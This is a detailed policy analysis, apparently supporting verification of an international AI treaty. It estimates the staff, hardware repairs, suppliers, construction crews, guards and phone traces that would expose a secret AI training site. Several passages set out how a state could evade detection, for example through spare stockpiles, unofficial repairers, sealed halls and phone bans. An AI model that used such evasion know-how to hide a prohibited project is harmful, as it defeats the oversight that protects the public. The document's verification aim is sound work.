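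These estimates put the reduction at 60 to 70 percent, but it could go further. Scher argues that once models are good enough at AI research, a project will need only computing power to do it, not human experts. Baker and colleagues expect that even then some people will remain as leaders, overseers, and staff who build and maintain the data center. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A model behind an air gap could refuse but couldn't report to anyone outside. A state could train the model not to refuse, but the people who did so would then know what the project was for.

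A smaller project is harder to find through its staff. In the earlier example, the project's 100 researchers made up one in eleven of those who had stopped publishing. If the project took only 20, they would make up one in 51. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise point out that a smaller facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

The verifier can do better by watching only the people with the rarest experience, whom AI is slowest to replace. Suppose a country has 50 engineers who have run very large clusters, and one of them disappears from public view in a normal year. If a secret project recruits five more that year, five of the six missing engineers work on it.

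### How experts go missing

Scientific papers usually list their authors' employers, so anyone can follow a researcher's career through them. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used such records to measure how many AI researchers were leaving universities for companies. The method works only while people keep publishing. After someone stops, their papers show only a last known employer and a date, so an investigator has to look at conference programs, public code, professional networking sites and former colleagues.

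A foreign agency may have trouble finding former colleagues of a secret project's researchers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes DeepSeek as staffed entirely by domestic researchers, many of whom have never studied or worked at a university abroad. If a secret project hired similar people, the agency would have fewer of their old classmates and supervisors to ask, and fewer people outside the country would notice if they stopped answering email.

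Recruiting also leaves evidence. If one candidate in three accepts, a project that hires 50 people has approached 150, and 100 of them have turned down a job that the recruiter would not fully describe. Those 100 know who approached them and which skills the recruiter wanted, even if they don't know what the job was. A state can avoid most of these refusals by transferring an existing team from a company it controls. It can also keep the team on the company's payroll so that its members don't appear to have changed employers, but the colleagues who have to cover for them will notice that they are gone.

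### Flerov and the silent journals

The best-known case of someone inferring a secret project from scientists' silence dates from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, and they reported it in an American journal. In early 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to the discovery. He found none. The leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Joseph Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program. Stalin authorized one later that year. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the subject, so it is hard to tell how much the letter mattered.

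Flerov's evidence was good because papers on a whole subject had stopped appearing. Many physicists had left their universities for war work such as radar, which could explain missing authors but not why nobody was writing about fission, the most exciting topic in physics two years earlier. But he could not learn from the journals where the work was, how many people were doing it or how far they had got. American physicists had been holding back fission papers since 1940, about two years before the army took charge of the bomb project, so for much of that time the papers were missing more because of caution than because of work on a bomb.

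Similar gaps have existed in AI publications for years. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, and the draft treaty notes that Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough for anyone to count their technical contributors. Anyone who repeated Flerov's search today would find several companies silent about their best work for ordinary commercial reasons, so another silent group would hardly stand out.

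His method still has some use where companies publish contributor lists. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published long ones, and an analyst can compare the lists for successive models. If 30 of DeepSeek-V3's 199 contributors disappeared from the next list and turned up nowhere else, that would be worth investigating, especially if most of them worked on large clusters. But the state could easily defeat this check by telling the company to keep the missing names on the list or to stop publishing one.

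### Proposals to monitor researchers' employment

A verifier who can't rely on publications could ask researchers where they work. Article IX of the draft treaty would let an international body monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related fields. It also provides for interviews and for resident auditors in high-risk organizations. Koopmanschap and Barten found employment monitoring in only one other proposal, by Scher and Thiergart.

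Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which builds on the draft treaty, does not list employment monitoring among its 28 measures. Several of the measures overlap with it:

- Intelligence agencies could use financial records to detect hiring, and talk to researchers and those close to them.
- Investigators could pose as recruiters for a covert project to see who is willing to join.
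- High-risk researchers could have to use work devices with monitoring software, overseen by inspectors.
- Employers could check badge records and network activity, as some companies already do to catch staff with a secret second job.

The last two apply to declared organizations. They could show that an engineer on a declared company's payroll is hardly ever there, which a verifier would need to know if a state had left its secret team on that payroll.

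The number of people to monitor depends on how broadly the verifier defines the group. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. If one analyst can keep track of 50 people, the first group requires 100 analysts and the second 1,400. Even the larger number is affordable for an agreement of this importance. But tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and nobody could monitor them all. According to the draft treaty, a determined intelligence community would probably notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but would be less likely to notice a few people working on an unconventional method with ordinary hardware.

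Employment records can be false. A government that hides a data center can also invent a job for an engineer at a weather institute, with a salary and an office. To check, the verifier would have to visit the institute or interview the engineer, who may have rehearsed. The draft treaty allows the home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, which protects the engineer from foreign pressure but makes it harder to speak freely.

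Privacy is a serious objection too. Scher warns that bad actors could use monitoring measures for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Most people on a register of researchers would have done nothing wrong, and some would live under governments that want to know whom they meet. The draft treaty would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but it sends the resulting reports to a council that includes the United States and China. Either country's intelligence service could use an up-to-date list of the other's best AI engineers to choose whom to recruit. A state with nothing to hide might refuse to supply the list for this reason alone.

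Paying researchers to stay in touch might meet less resistance. The draft treaty's precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work and contact with foreign scientists. A similar center for AI would know where its participants worked because it paid for their projects. It could not force anyone to join, and a state with a secret site would presumably keep its most useful engineers out. If a country's cluster specialists were the only group that never applied, a verifier would have reason to ask what they were doing.

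## Hardware failures and the technicians they require

Technicians have to replace faulty server parts by hand, although engineers can run the training software from a desk and AI can do part of the engineers' work. At a site with 100,000 chips, these repairs happen many times a day, so the project needs technicians and spare parts for as long as it runs.

### Why one fault stops the whole run

An H100 server holds eight AI chips, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, drives, power supplies and many cables. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 parts that a technician can replace in each machine. Outside the server there are switches, pumps or fans for cooling, and optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light. Most of these parts last for years, but a large cluster has so many that something is always failing.

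In ordinary training, the chips average their gradients at every step, so if one chip stops, the rest wait. The operators replace the faulty server with a healthy one, rebuild the network connections and restart every chip from the latest checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes up to ten minutes at Meta with about 100,000 chips.

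Larger clusters stop more often. If a cluster has N similar parts that fail independently, each after M hours on average, the average time between failures is

M / N

*MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that lasts five years. With 100,000 such links, one fails every 26 minutes, or about 55 a day. Real links can be much more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and switches fail each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have 57 failures a month.

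The formula is also unreliable for comparing different clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-chip job at Meta and 2.7 hours for a 16,000-chip job. Scaling up from the smaller job, the formula would have predicted half an hour for the larger one.

### The Llama 3 run

The larger of those jobs was the training of Llama 3, which is still the usual baseline because Meta published a full list of the causes of its interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 H100s. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware (the built-in software that controls hardware), and the other 419 were unexpected. The table compares those 419 with the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for a later Meta run.

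| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 chips | Later run, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI chip | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Memory attached to the chip | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | – | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Wrong results without an error message | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
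| Storage drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Power supply | 3 (1%) | – |
| Cooling | – | 2 (0.3%) |
| Everything else | 66 (16%) | 156 (23%) |

Power supply and cooling failures rarely stop a run, because operators install more of both than they need. Faulty chips were less of a problem in the second run than in the first. Salpekar and colleagues attribute this to fixes for specific faults and to quick removal of misbehaving chips. The 37 cases of wrong results came from only seven servers, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days.

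Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 chips, or 7.8 a day. At the example site, 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour, if interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips. This estimate also assumes that the site uses H100s of the same quality and that all of them work on one run. If the site lost ten minutes of training to each interruption, it would lose almost eight hours a day.

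Software can reduce that loss. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model, so a fault stops only one group. In their tests with 98,000 chips, the delay per failure fell from ten minutes to three, and the share of time spent on useful training rose from 44 to 80 percent. The secret project's distributed-systems engineers would have to build something similar.

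### Newer measurements

| Cluster | Measured or estimated rate | Interruptions per day at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days | 47 |
| Meta's later run | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 29 |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | One every 18 minutes | 80 |
| 504 Nvidia B200 chips in South Korea | 17 in 55 days | 27 |

The two newer Meta figures differ almost threefold, possibly because new clusters fail more often until their operators find the weak parts. The phone maker vivo cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, according to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). A secret site that runs for only a year would spend much of its life in this early period, especially if the state had bought its hardware in several batches.

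The South Korean figures come from the software company Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). A B200 has roughly 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so the site would need about 44,000 B200s. Seventeen failures are too few to give a precise failure rate. Newer chips are also not always more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many memory errors per chip as the older A100s.

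A state that can't buy Nvidia chips might use Huawei's. China Telecom trained its TeleChat2 models on up to 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between core hardware failures. Optical modules caused 19 percent of the hardware failures and chip memory 18 percent. At that rate, even if the example site needed 300,000 of these chips, it would have only about nine core hardware failures a day. China Telecom probably counted fewer kinds of fault than Meta did, so the low rate is weak evidence that Huawei's chips are more reliable.

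The latest Nvidia systems put 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack, where they work almost as a single machine. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* explains that a fault can therefore affect several of the rack's trays at once. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, reported downtime from the backplane, the wiring that joins the trays. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, such faults could take hours to isolate and fix, and Nvidia recommends using 64 of the 72 chips and keeping the rest as spares.

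Liquid cooling systems also leak. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) assumes three to five leaks a year per 100 racks, each taking about six hours to repair. The example site would need about 600 of the 72-chip racks, so at that rate it would have 18 to 30 leaks a year.

### Which faults need a technician

Software handles most interruptions. During the Llama 3 run, people had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. On a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced chips, jobs recovered automatically from 43 percent of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98 percent in July, according to *SIGMA* (2025). But a job recovers by continuing on other machines, and the broken server still needs repair before the site can use it again.

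In 19 jobs with at least 9,600 chips each, removing a machine resolved 32.5 percent of failures, restarting on the same machines 22.7 percent, and going back to an earlier version of the code 9.2 percent (Wan, Liu and colleagues, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). Restarts can resolve a much larger share of failures in a small cluster. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 chips in which they resolved 73 percent. In Lablup's cluster, ten of the 17 failures produced an error code, and for all ten Nvidia recommends a restart, a reset or a reboot, which an operator can do remotely.

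If 32.5 percent of the example site's 47 daily interruptions lead to the removal of a server, technicians handle about 15 servers a day. Two other failure rates give similar results, assuming that both are percentages of servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, which would mean 8 to 21 of the site's 12,500 servers a day. Vivo's improved rate of 0.1 percent a day would mean 12 or 13.

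Some of the removed servers will be healthy, because when ByteDance's software can't quickly find the faulty machines, it removes a whole group, typically eight, of which only one or two are faulty. Fifteen a day is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how many servers need repair.

### Parts per month and technicians per shift

Wen and colleagues describe how Google repairs a server. Software takes the machine out of service and tests it for many hours. A diagnostic program then identifies the part that is probably faulty, and a technician usually starts by reseating it (taking it out and plugging it back in). If the server fails the tests again, the technician replaces the part, and if several attempts fail, an expert takes over.

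For the example site, suppose an average server needs 1.5 such rounds and each takes a technician two hours, including walking, lifting and record-keeping. Suppose also that half the servers need a new part and the other half only need a part reseated.

Other parts fail without stopping the run. At Alibaba's rate, the site would lose 57 network links a month. It has about 125,000 drives and, at six per server, 75,000 power supplies. If 1 percent of each fail in a year, the site would also lose about 100 drives and 60 power supplies a month. Fans and other small parts might bring the total to 300 failures a month, or ten a day, each requiring an hour of work.

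| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per day | 29 | 47 | 80 |
| Servers needing a technician per day | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Hours of work on them per day | 27 | 45 | 78 |
| Hours of work on small parts per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight-hour shifts per day, with six hours of actual repairs in each | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Technicians at work at any time | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Technicians on the team, at five per round-the-clock post | 10 | 15 | 25 |
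| New parts per month | 440 | 530 | 690 |

The site also needs people for its power and cooling equipment. They may have little to do on most days, but a failed pump can overheat a whole hall within minutes, so at least one electrician and one cooling engineer should always be present. That adds ten people and brings the middle estimate to 25.

Staffing plans for much larger sites suggest a similar number. In 2024, Meta announced a data center in Louisiana planned for more than 2 gigawatts, where the state government expected at least 500 permanent jobs. Scaled down to 130 megawatts, that is about 33 people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, would have about 100 full-time workers, which scales to 11. These figures include managers and other staff but may leave out contractors. A small site also needs more people per megawatt, because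 someone has to be there at night even when there is little to repair.

A team of 25 is unlikely to attract attention by its size, since many ordinary businesses employ more people. The technicians also do not need rare skills. Any large data center trains people to swap server parts, so a state with a cloud industry can hire from thousands of candidates. But the technicians handle the hardware every day and will almost certainly realize that they are maintaining tens of thousands of AI chips.

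The flow of parts is also small, since one or two vans could deliver 530 a month. The drives, fans and cables are the same kinds that an ordinary data center receives, but replacement AI chips are more distinctive. If two thirds of the servers that need a new part need a chip, the site replaces about 150 chips a month, or 1,800 a year.

### What suppliers learn

Even the largest companies need help from their suppliers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two Meta clusters, thanks Nvidia's teams in two Israeli towns for helping to sort out failures at scale. *ReviveMoE* reports that many of IBM's failures had to be repaired by the vendor. In the South Korean project, five organizations, including Nvidia's local branch and the storage company VAST Data, shared one monitoring system. Together they traced a storage problem that appeared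 with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four.

A secret site would face such problems too, and each way of getting help gives a supplier different information.

| Contact | What the supplier can learn |
|---|---|
| Warranty return | The part's serial number, which can identify the server or rack it came from, and the kind of fault |
| Visit by a vendor's engineer | The location, the size of the cluster and the names of the staff |
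| Remote diagnosis from log files | The number of machines, how they are connected and which software they run |
| Firmware download | The customer's account and the type of hardware |
| Order for spare parts | The type, the quantity and a delivery address |

Warranty returns also reveal the size of a cluster to the chip manufacturer. If customers return 1.8 percent of a certain chip each year, and one customer returns 150 in a month, that customer probably has about 100,000. A front company can hide the customer's name, but it would still have to explain why it owns so many chips.

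The state can avoid this by giving up the warranty and buying spares. At around $30,000 each, 1,800 spare chips would cost $54 million, about 1 percent of the cost of the site. It might also use an independent repairer. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialized in repairing Nvidia chips that American rules barred from the country, and one of them said it could fix up to 500 a month. Such a company would see the chips but would not have to know where they came from.

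Firmware updates are harder to avoid. The Llama 3 run stopped at least once a day for automated maintenance such as firmware and operating-system upgrades. An air-gapped site can skip most security patches, but some updates fix faults that stop the run. In Meta's later run, a firmware bug left storage drives unable to write data. Someone at another address can download the fix and send it in with the monthly software delivery, so the supplier learns little from it. If the fault is new, though, the supplier may need the site's log files before it can write a fix.

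A visit by a foreign engineer would be the most revealing contact, and a state would try hard to avoid one. This is easier if the state makes its own chips. China Telecom's report thanks two Huawei teams for engineering support, and a government could require engineers giving similar help at a secret site to keep quiet. The supplier would then know the cluster in detail, but a verifier would have to get that information from the supplier's employees.

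### Running the site with fewer visits

Spare servers let the run continue until a technician has time to repair the broken ones. Small clusters have kept a large share of spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes four for 60 servers in use, and Lablup had three for 60. A large cluster needs a much smaller share. Wan and colleagues estimate how many servers will fail in a day and keep enough spares to cover 99 percent of days. By this method, the example site, with an average of 15 failures a day, would need about 25 spares, or 0.2 percent of its servers, provided that technicians return broken servers to service within a day.

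The state could also stockpile a year's supply of parts, about 6,400 in the middle case, and so need no deliveries after the start. But it would be hard to know which parts to buy. For example, no one would have stocked up for the faulty drives in Meta's later run. A stockpile also would not reduce the technicians' work.

Leaving broken servers in place saves both parts and labor, at a cost in computing power. With 15 failures a day among 12,500 servers, each server has a 0.12 percent chance of failing on a given day. If nobody repaired anything, the share still working after t days would be

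e^(−0.0012 × t)

After a year, 65 percent would be left. Averaged over the year, the site would lose 19 percent of its computing power (12 percent in the low case and 30 percent in the high case). To offset the average loss, the state would have to install about 23 percent more servers at the start. The extra servers and their networking would cost close to $1 billion and require more power and space.

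The real loss could be smaller because some machines fail repeatedly. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators or software kept a server out of a job. Vivo found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. If half of the example site's repairs are on machines that have already been repaired, the site would lose about 10 percent of the year's computing by abandoning each server at its first failure.

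Periodic visits are a compromise. If a crew came once a month, an average of 225 servers, less than 2 percent of the total, would be waiting for repair. But a month of repairs takes about 1,650 hours, so 20 technicians, each doing six hours of repairs a day, would need about two weeks. The site would have fewer journeys to hide but more people on each, so a small resident crew might attract less notice.

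The best evidence that servers can run unattended comes from Project Natick, in which Microsoft sank a sealed steel vessel full of them off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018. All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers* reports that six of the 855 servers in the nitrogen-filled vessel failed in just over 25 months, during which nobody could reach them. Eight of 135 similar servers on land failed in the same period. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* gives these losses as 0.7 percent and 5.9 percent, and Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives the underwater failure rate as one eighth of the rate on land.

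The leading explanation for the underwater datacenter's low failure rate, according to Hackaday's *Underwater datacenter proves to be a success* (2020), is that dry nitrogen reduces corrosion and that no people were there to bump into the equipment. The sea itself may have had little effect. A state could fill a sealed hall on land with nitrogen, though technicians would need breathing equipment to enter.

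But Natick's servers were not built for AI training. CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead* describes 12 racks of servers with programmable accelerator chips, which use much less power than an H100 server. Even on land, only about 3 percent of them failed each year. The middle estimate for the example site is 44 repairs a year per 100 servers, about 15 times as many. If sealing also cut that rate to an eighth, the site could run for a year without repairs and lose less than 3 percent of its computing. Sealing would probably help less than that, because many AI servers fail from faults in hot, heavily loaded chips and memory, which nitrogen doesn't prevent.

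Robots could take over some repairs, such as replacing a drive or an optical module, which takes much the same movement every time. Nvidia's 72-chip racks also suit robots, because an operator can swap out a faulty tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. Reseating a cable deep inside a server is much harder to automate. Better diagnosis also helps. Google's AI system chose the repair automatically for 94 percent of H100 cases, compared with 83 percent under the older rules, and reduced the average repair time by 18 percent.

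Robots and good fault diagnosis might cut the technicians on duty from three to one or two, though this is a guess. They would not replace the electrician and the cooling engineer, who are there for rare emergencies, and somebody would have to repair the robots. The state can leave a single server broken for months, but a failed coolant pump or main switchboard can shut down hundreds of servers at once, and a person has to go in to fix it.

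## Builders, guards and the total headcount

Researchers and technicians are only a small share of the people who would see a secret site. Builders would put up the halls and wire them, and guards, cooks and drivers would work there for as long as the site runs. All of these people would know where the site is, even though most of them need to know nothing about AI.

### Construction crews

Nearly 10,000 construction workers helped build the first data center at Fairwater, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, over two years, and nearly 550 full-time employees now work there, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* puts the daily peak at more than 3,000 builders. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Construction Owners reports about 6,000 workers and a forecast of 300 permanent jobs. *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that about 350 people were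 working in March at the site the British company Nscale is building in Narvik, northern Norway. The company planned for at least 1,500, and the town's administrator expected 200 permanent jobs.

The table scales these numbers to 130 megawatts. The power figures for Fairwater and Abilene are estimates from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and a later Epoch AI ranking, and they cover only the computing equipment. The Narvik figure comes from Perrigo and covers everything in the first phase.

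| Campus | Megawatts | Builders at peak | Permanent staff | Builders, scaled | Permanent staff, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first building | 369 | 3,000 | 550 | 1,060 | 190 |
| Narvik, first phase | 230 | 1,500 | 200 | 850 | 110 |
| Abilene | 824 | 6,000 | 300 | 950 | 50 |

The Narvik row may be too low. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 92 megawatts of computing equipment in the first two of three buildings. All three might have about 140 megawatts, close to the example site's total, so the scaled peak would be about 1,400 builders.

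Forecasts of permanent staff vary even for a single campus. The Wall Street Journal's figure for Abilene was about 100, but the city's tax agreements require more than 400 employees, according to *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026). The forecast for Colossus, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, needs no scaling because the site opened with 100,000 H100s. In December 2024, local officials expected about 320 permanent jobs in its first phase, WREG reported.

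Because crews come and go, many more people work on a site than are there at the peak. At Fairwater's rate, the example site would have about 3,500 builders in total. A state worried about leaks could instead keep one crew from start to finish. Microsoft (2025) planned for 12.1 million hours of work and 2,960 jobs at the peak of its Wisconsin projects, or about 4,100 hours per peak job. With 1,060 builders at its peak, the example site would take 4.3 million hours. One person works about 4,000 hours in two years, so roughly 1,100 people could build the site in that time. But they would have to work in several trades, or the electricians would be idle while others poured the foundations.

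Few of these builders would be on the operator's payroll. *Arbeidsoppgaver i datasenternæringen* (Thorbjørnsen, Oppegaard and Steen, 2026) cites a survey in which Norwegian data center companies reported about 400 full-time positions of their own in 2024, and about 4,400 including hired staff and subcontractors. A verifier who checked only the companies' own employees would miss about ten of every eleven positions.

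Most of the work resembles that on any other industrial building, so a concrete worker may learn nothing about the building's purpose. But an electrician who has wired one data center will probably recognize another. Electrical work can make up 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget, according to union figures that TechSpot cites.

Builders may also have grievances. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) describes a Romanian electrical tester at a Google site in Belgium who had a week-by-week contract and feared dismissal if he refused late requests. Workers like him talked to reporters, but about ordinary commercial sites. A state could use military engineers, who would be easier to discipline, and it could also finish the building before it signed any agreement. The builders would then have witnessed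 nothing illegal, but they could still give a verifier the address.

### Guards and counterintelligence officers

A round-the-clock guard post takes about five people, just as a technician's does. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,700 of them after leave, illness and training, which gives

8,760 / 1,700 ≈ 5.2 people

A lean plan might have one guard at the gate, one at the door, one watching the cameras, one on patrol and two ready to respond to an alarm. Filling these six posts takes about 30 people. A larger site with several entrances, a vehicle inspection bay and a response team of six could have 20 posts, or about 100 people. Using soldiers who worked 2,500 hours a year would cut the need from about five people per post to 3.5.

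Thorbjørnsen and colleagues found that Norwegian data centers have guards throughout construction and that customers often demand secrecy and strict access control, so guards alone don't make a site suspicious. Twenty guard posts around a site described as a grain store would be much harder to explain.

Counterintelligence officers check the backgrounds of new staff, watch for contact with foreign agents and investigate leaks. If each background check takes ten hours, checking 3,500 builders would take 35,000 hours, enough to keep ten officers busy for the two years of construction. With 1,100 builders, three officers would be enough. Others would have to watch the permanent staff, so the project might employ between 5 and 20 counterintelligence officers in total.

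### The headcount

The low case assumes that the state builds on an existing military base, which already has housing, a kitchen and a clinic. One construction crew stays throughout, and AI does much of the research work. In the high case, the site is new and remote, construction crews come and go, and the researchers use 2025 methods. The site also needs its own services. Staffing three kitchen posts and a nurse's post around the clock takes 20 people, and another 30 work as drivers, cleaners and groundskeepers. Half the permanent staff bring a partner and a child.

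The estimate for server installers assumes that each of the 12,500 servers takes four to eight hours to mount, cable and test, and that the job lasts six months. The numbers for designers and support staff are guesses.

| Group | Low | High | Time on the project | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and planners | 20 | 80 | Months | The power and cooling per rack, which suggest AI chips |
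| Builders | 1,100 | 3,500 | Weeks to two years | That a large site exists, and where |
| Server installers | 60 | 120 | Six months | That it holds AI chips, and roughly how many |
| Researchers and engineers | 20 | 200 | A year or more | That it trains AI and, in most cases, that this breaks an agreement |
| Technicians, electricians and cooling engineers | 20 | 35 | The whole run | That it holds AI chips |
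| Guards | 30 | 100 | The whole run, or in rotation | Where it is, and who comes and goes |
| Counterintelligence officers | 5 | 20 | From planning to the end | The staff's names, the AI chips and the breach |
| Cooks, cleaners, drivers and medical staff | 10 | 50 | The whole run | Where it is, and how many people work there |
| All workers | about 1,300 | about 4,100 | | |
| Families living nearby | 0 | about 400 | As long as the staff | The town, and whatever cover story they hear |

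The permanent staff number about 85 in the low case and 405 in the high case. Excluding researchers, who at commercial sites usually work elsewhere, leaves 65 and 205, close to the scaled range of 50 to 190.

In both cases, only about a tenth of the workers would know or could guess that the site holds AI chips. Managers might tell the technicians that the project is legal, but if the agreement is in the news, anyone who handles thousands of AI chips in an unmarked building can work out that it isn't. The other workers could still help a verifier, since a driver who knows only the address and an installer who knows only the cargo would together reveal the site.

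### Housing, traffic and meals

A large construction crew can visibly affect a town, as happened in Abilene. Average rent there reached $2,395 a month in early 2026, up $1,000 in a year, Chow reports. Motels and trailer parks were full, some workers slept in their cars, and traffic clogged the highway to the site every morning. Sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40 percent above the average of the previous four years. A local builder told The Texas Tribune that a house now took him two months longer to finish because data centers were competing for the same limited pool of electricians.

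Abilene has about 125,000 residents, so its 6,000 data center workers equal about 5 percent of the population. The example site's 1,000 or so builders would equal the same share of a town of about 20,000. A new mine or oil field would also fill motels, but it would need fewer electricians. Near a large city, a thousand extra workers might not measurably affect rents.

A state can reduce the strain on a town by housing the builders elsewhere. Wilkins (2026), in *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge*, reports that Nscale rented a barge to do this for a 30-megawatt site in Norway. But a barge or a large workers' camp is visible from above. For the permanent staff, a state might even close a whole town to outsiders, as the Soviet Union did for its nuclear program.

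Caterers can estimate the size of a workforce from their orders. Goldman (2026) describes a couple in rural Louisiana preparing more than 1,600 tacos for the builders of Hyperion, Meta's large campus there. According to Meta's *One Year In* (2025), dozens of local vendors supplied daily meals. An army kitchen would hide the orders from local restaurants, but its food suppliers could still make a similar estimate.

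These effects mostly disappear once the builders leave. On a weekday, about 40 people would be at the example site in the low case and 270 in the high case. Satellite analysts could count their cars, but not if staff came by bus, which would take one or two buses in the low case and about six in the high. Deliveries also become rare. Microsoft tells its Wisconsin neighbors that a working data center, unlike a distribution warehouse, has no constant truck traffic. The lack of trucks would help a covert site go unnoticed, but it would look odd if the state had disguised the site as a warehouse.

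### Phones and the Strava heat map

Most workers carry phones. A mobile network records which mast each phone connects to, so its operator could see a new group of phones arrive in an empty valley. A state can keep its own operators' records secret, but it has less control over foreign apps that collect their users' locations.

In late 2017 Strava, which makes an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a heat map on which routes glowed more brightly the more often people used them. The map drew on more than three trillion data points from an app with over 27 million users, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that American military bases stood out on the map.

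Strava's activity map was most useful where few people used the app. Fortune (2018) reports that the tracks are hard to interpret in North America and Europe because so many people there record their exercise, but that in war zones almost the only people with fitness trackers were soldiers and aid workers. According to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), even one soldier's patrol route could show up.

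Satellite images already showed most of these bases, so the map mainly added information about the people inside, such as where they ran and which roads they used. But FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian report on a large base that was missing from Google's and Apple's satellite views. Soldiers' jogging routes revealed its internal layout.

The example site has far fewer people than a large base, but one careless runner could still leave a visible track on Strava, an exercise-tracking app. In 2018, about one person in 280 worldwide had a Strava account. If the permanent staff had accounts at that rate, the chance that at least one did would be 26 percent with 85 people and 76 percent with 405. The chance of a visible track is lower, because not every user records runs at work and people can turn off sharing. A track around an isolated building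 would show that people spend time there, but not what they do.

A state can ban phones and trackers, and it has had years to learn from the US military's mistake with fitness trackers. *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reported that the military was already reviewing its policies, and in August 2018 the military barred troops from using location features in operational areas. But a ban is hard to enforce on thousands of builders, and it can also leave a trace. If 40 phones go silent on the same road every morning and reconnect every evening, someone with the network's records might investigate where the road leads.

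### Security staff as a source of leaks

Guards who collect phones at the gate prevent some leaks, but they also know where the site is. Suppose N people work there without any security staff, and each has the same small chance p of leaking within a year. The expected number of leaks is N × p. Now the state adds G security staff, who are as likely to leak as anyone else, and their work reduces everyone's chance by a fraction r. The expected number becomes

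(N + G) × p × (1 − r)

Adding G security staff to N other staff lowers the risk of a leak only if the share of leaks they prevent, r, is greater than G / (N + G). In the low case, 35 of the 85 permanent staff work in security, so they would have to prevent at least 41 percent of leaks to offset the risk they add. In the high case, with 120 out of 405, the figure is 30 percent. Good security staff can probably do better than that. A guard who never enters the halls can also reveal less than a researcher, but can still reveal the site's location, which may be what a verifier is missing.

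The state would have trouble finding out how well its security works. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, warns that capable insiders act covertly and the best may never be found, so organizations tend to underestimate how many they have. After a year without a known leak, the state still might not know whether anyone had talked.

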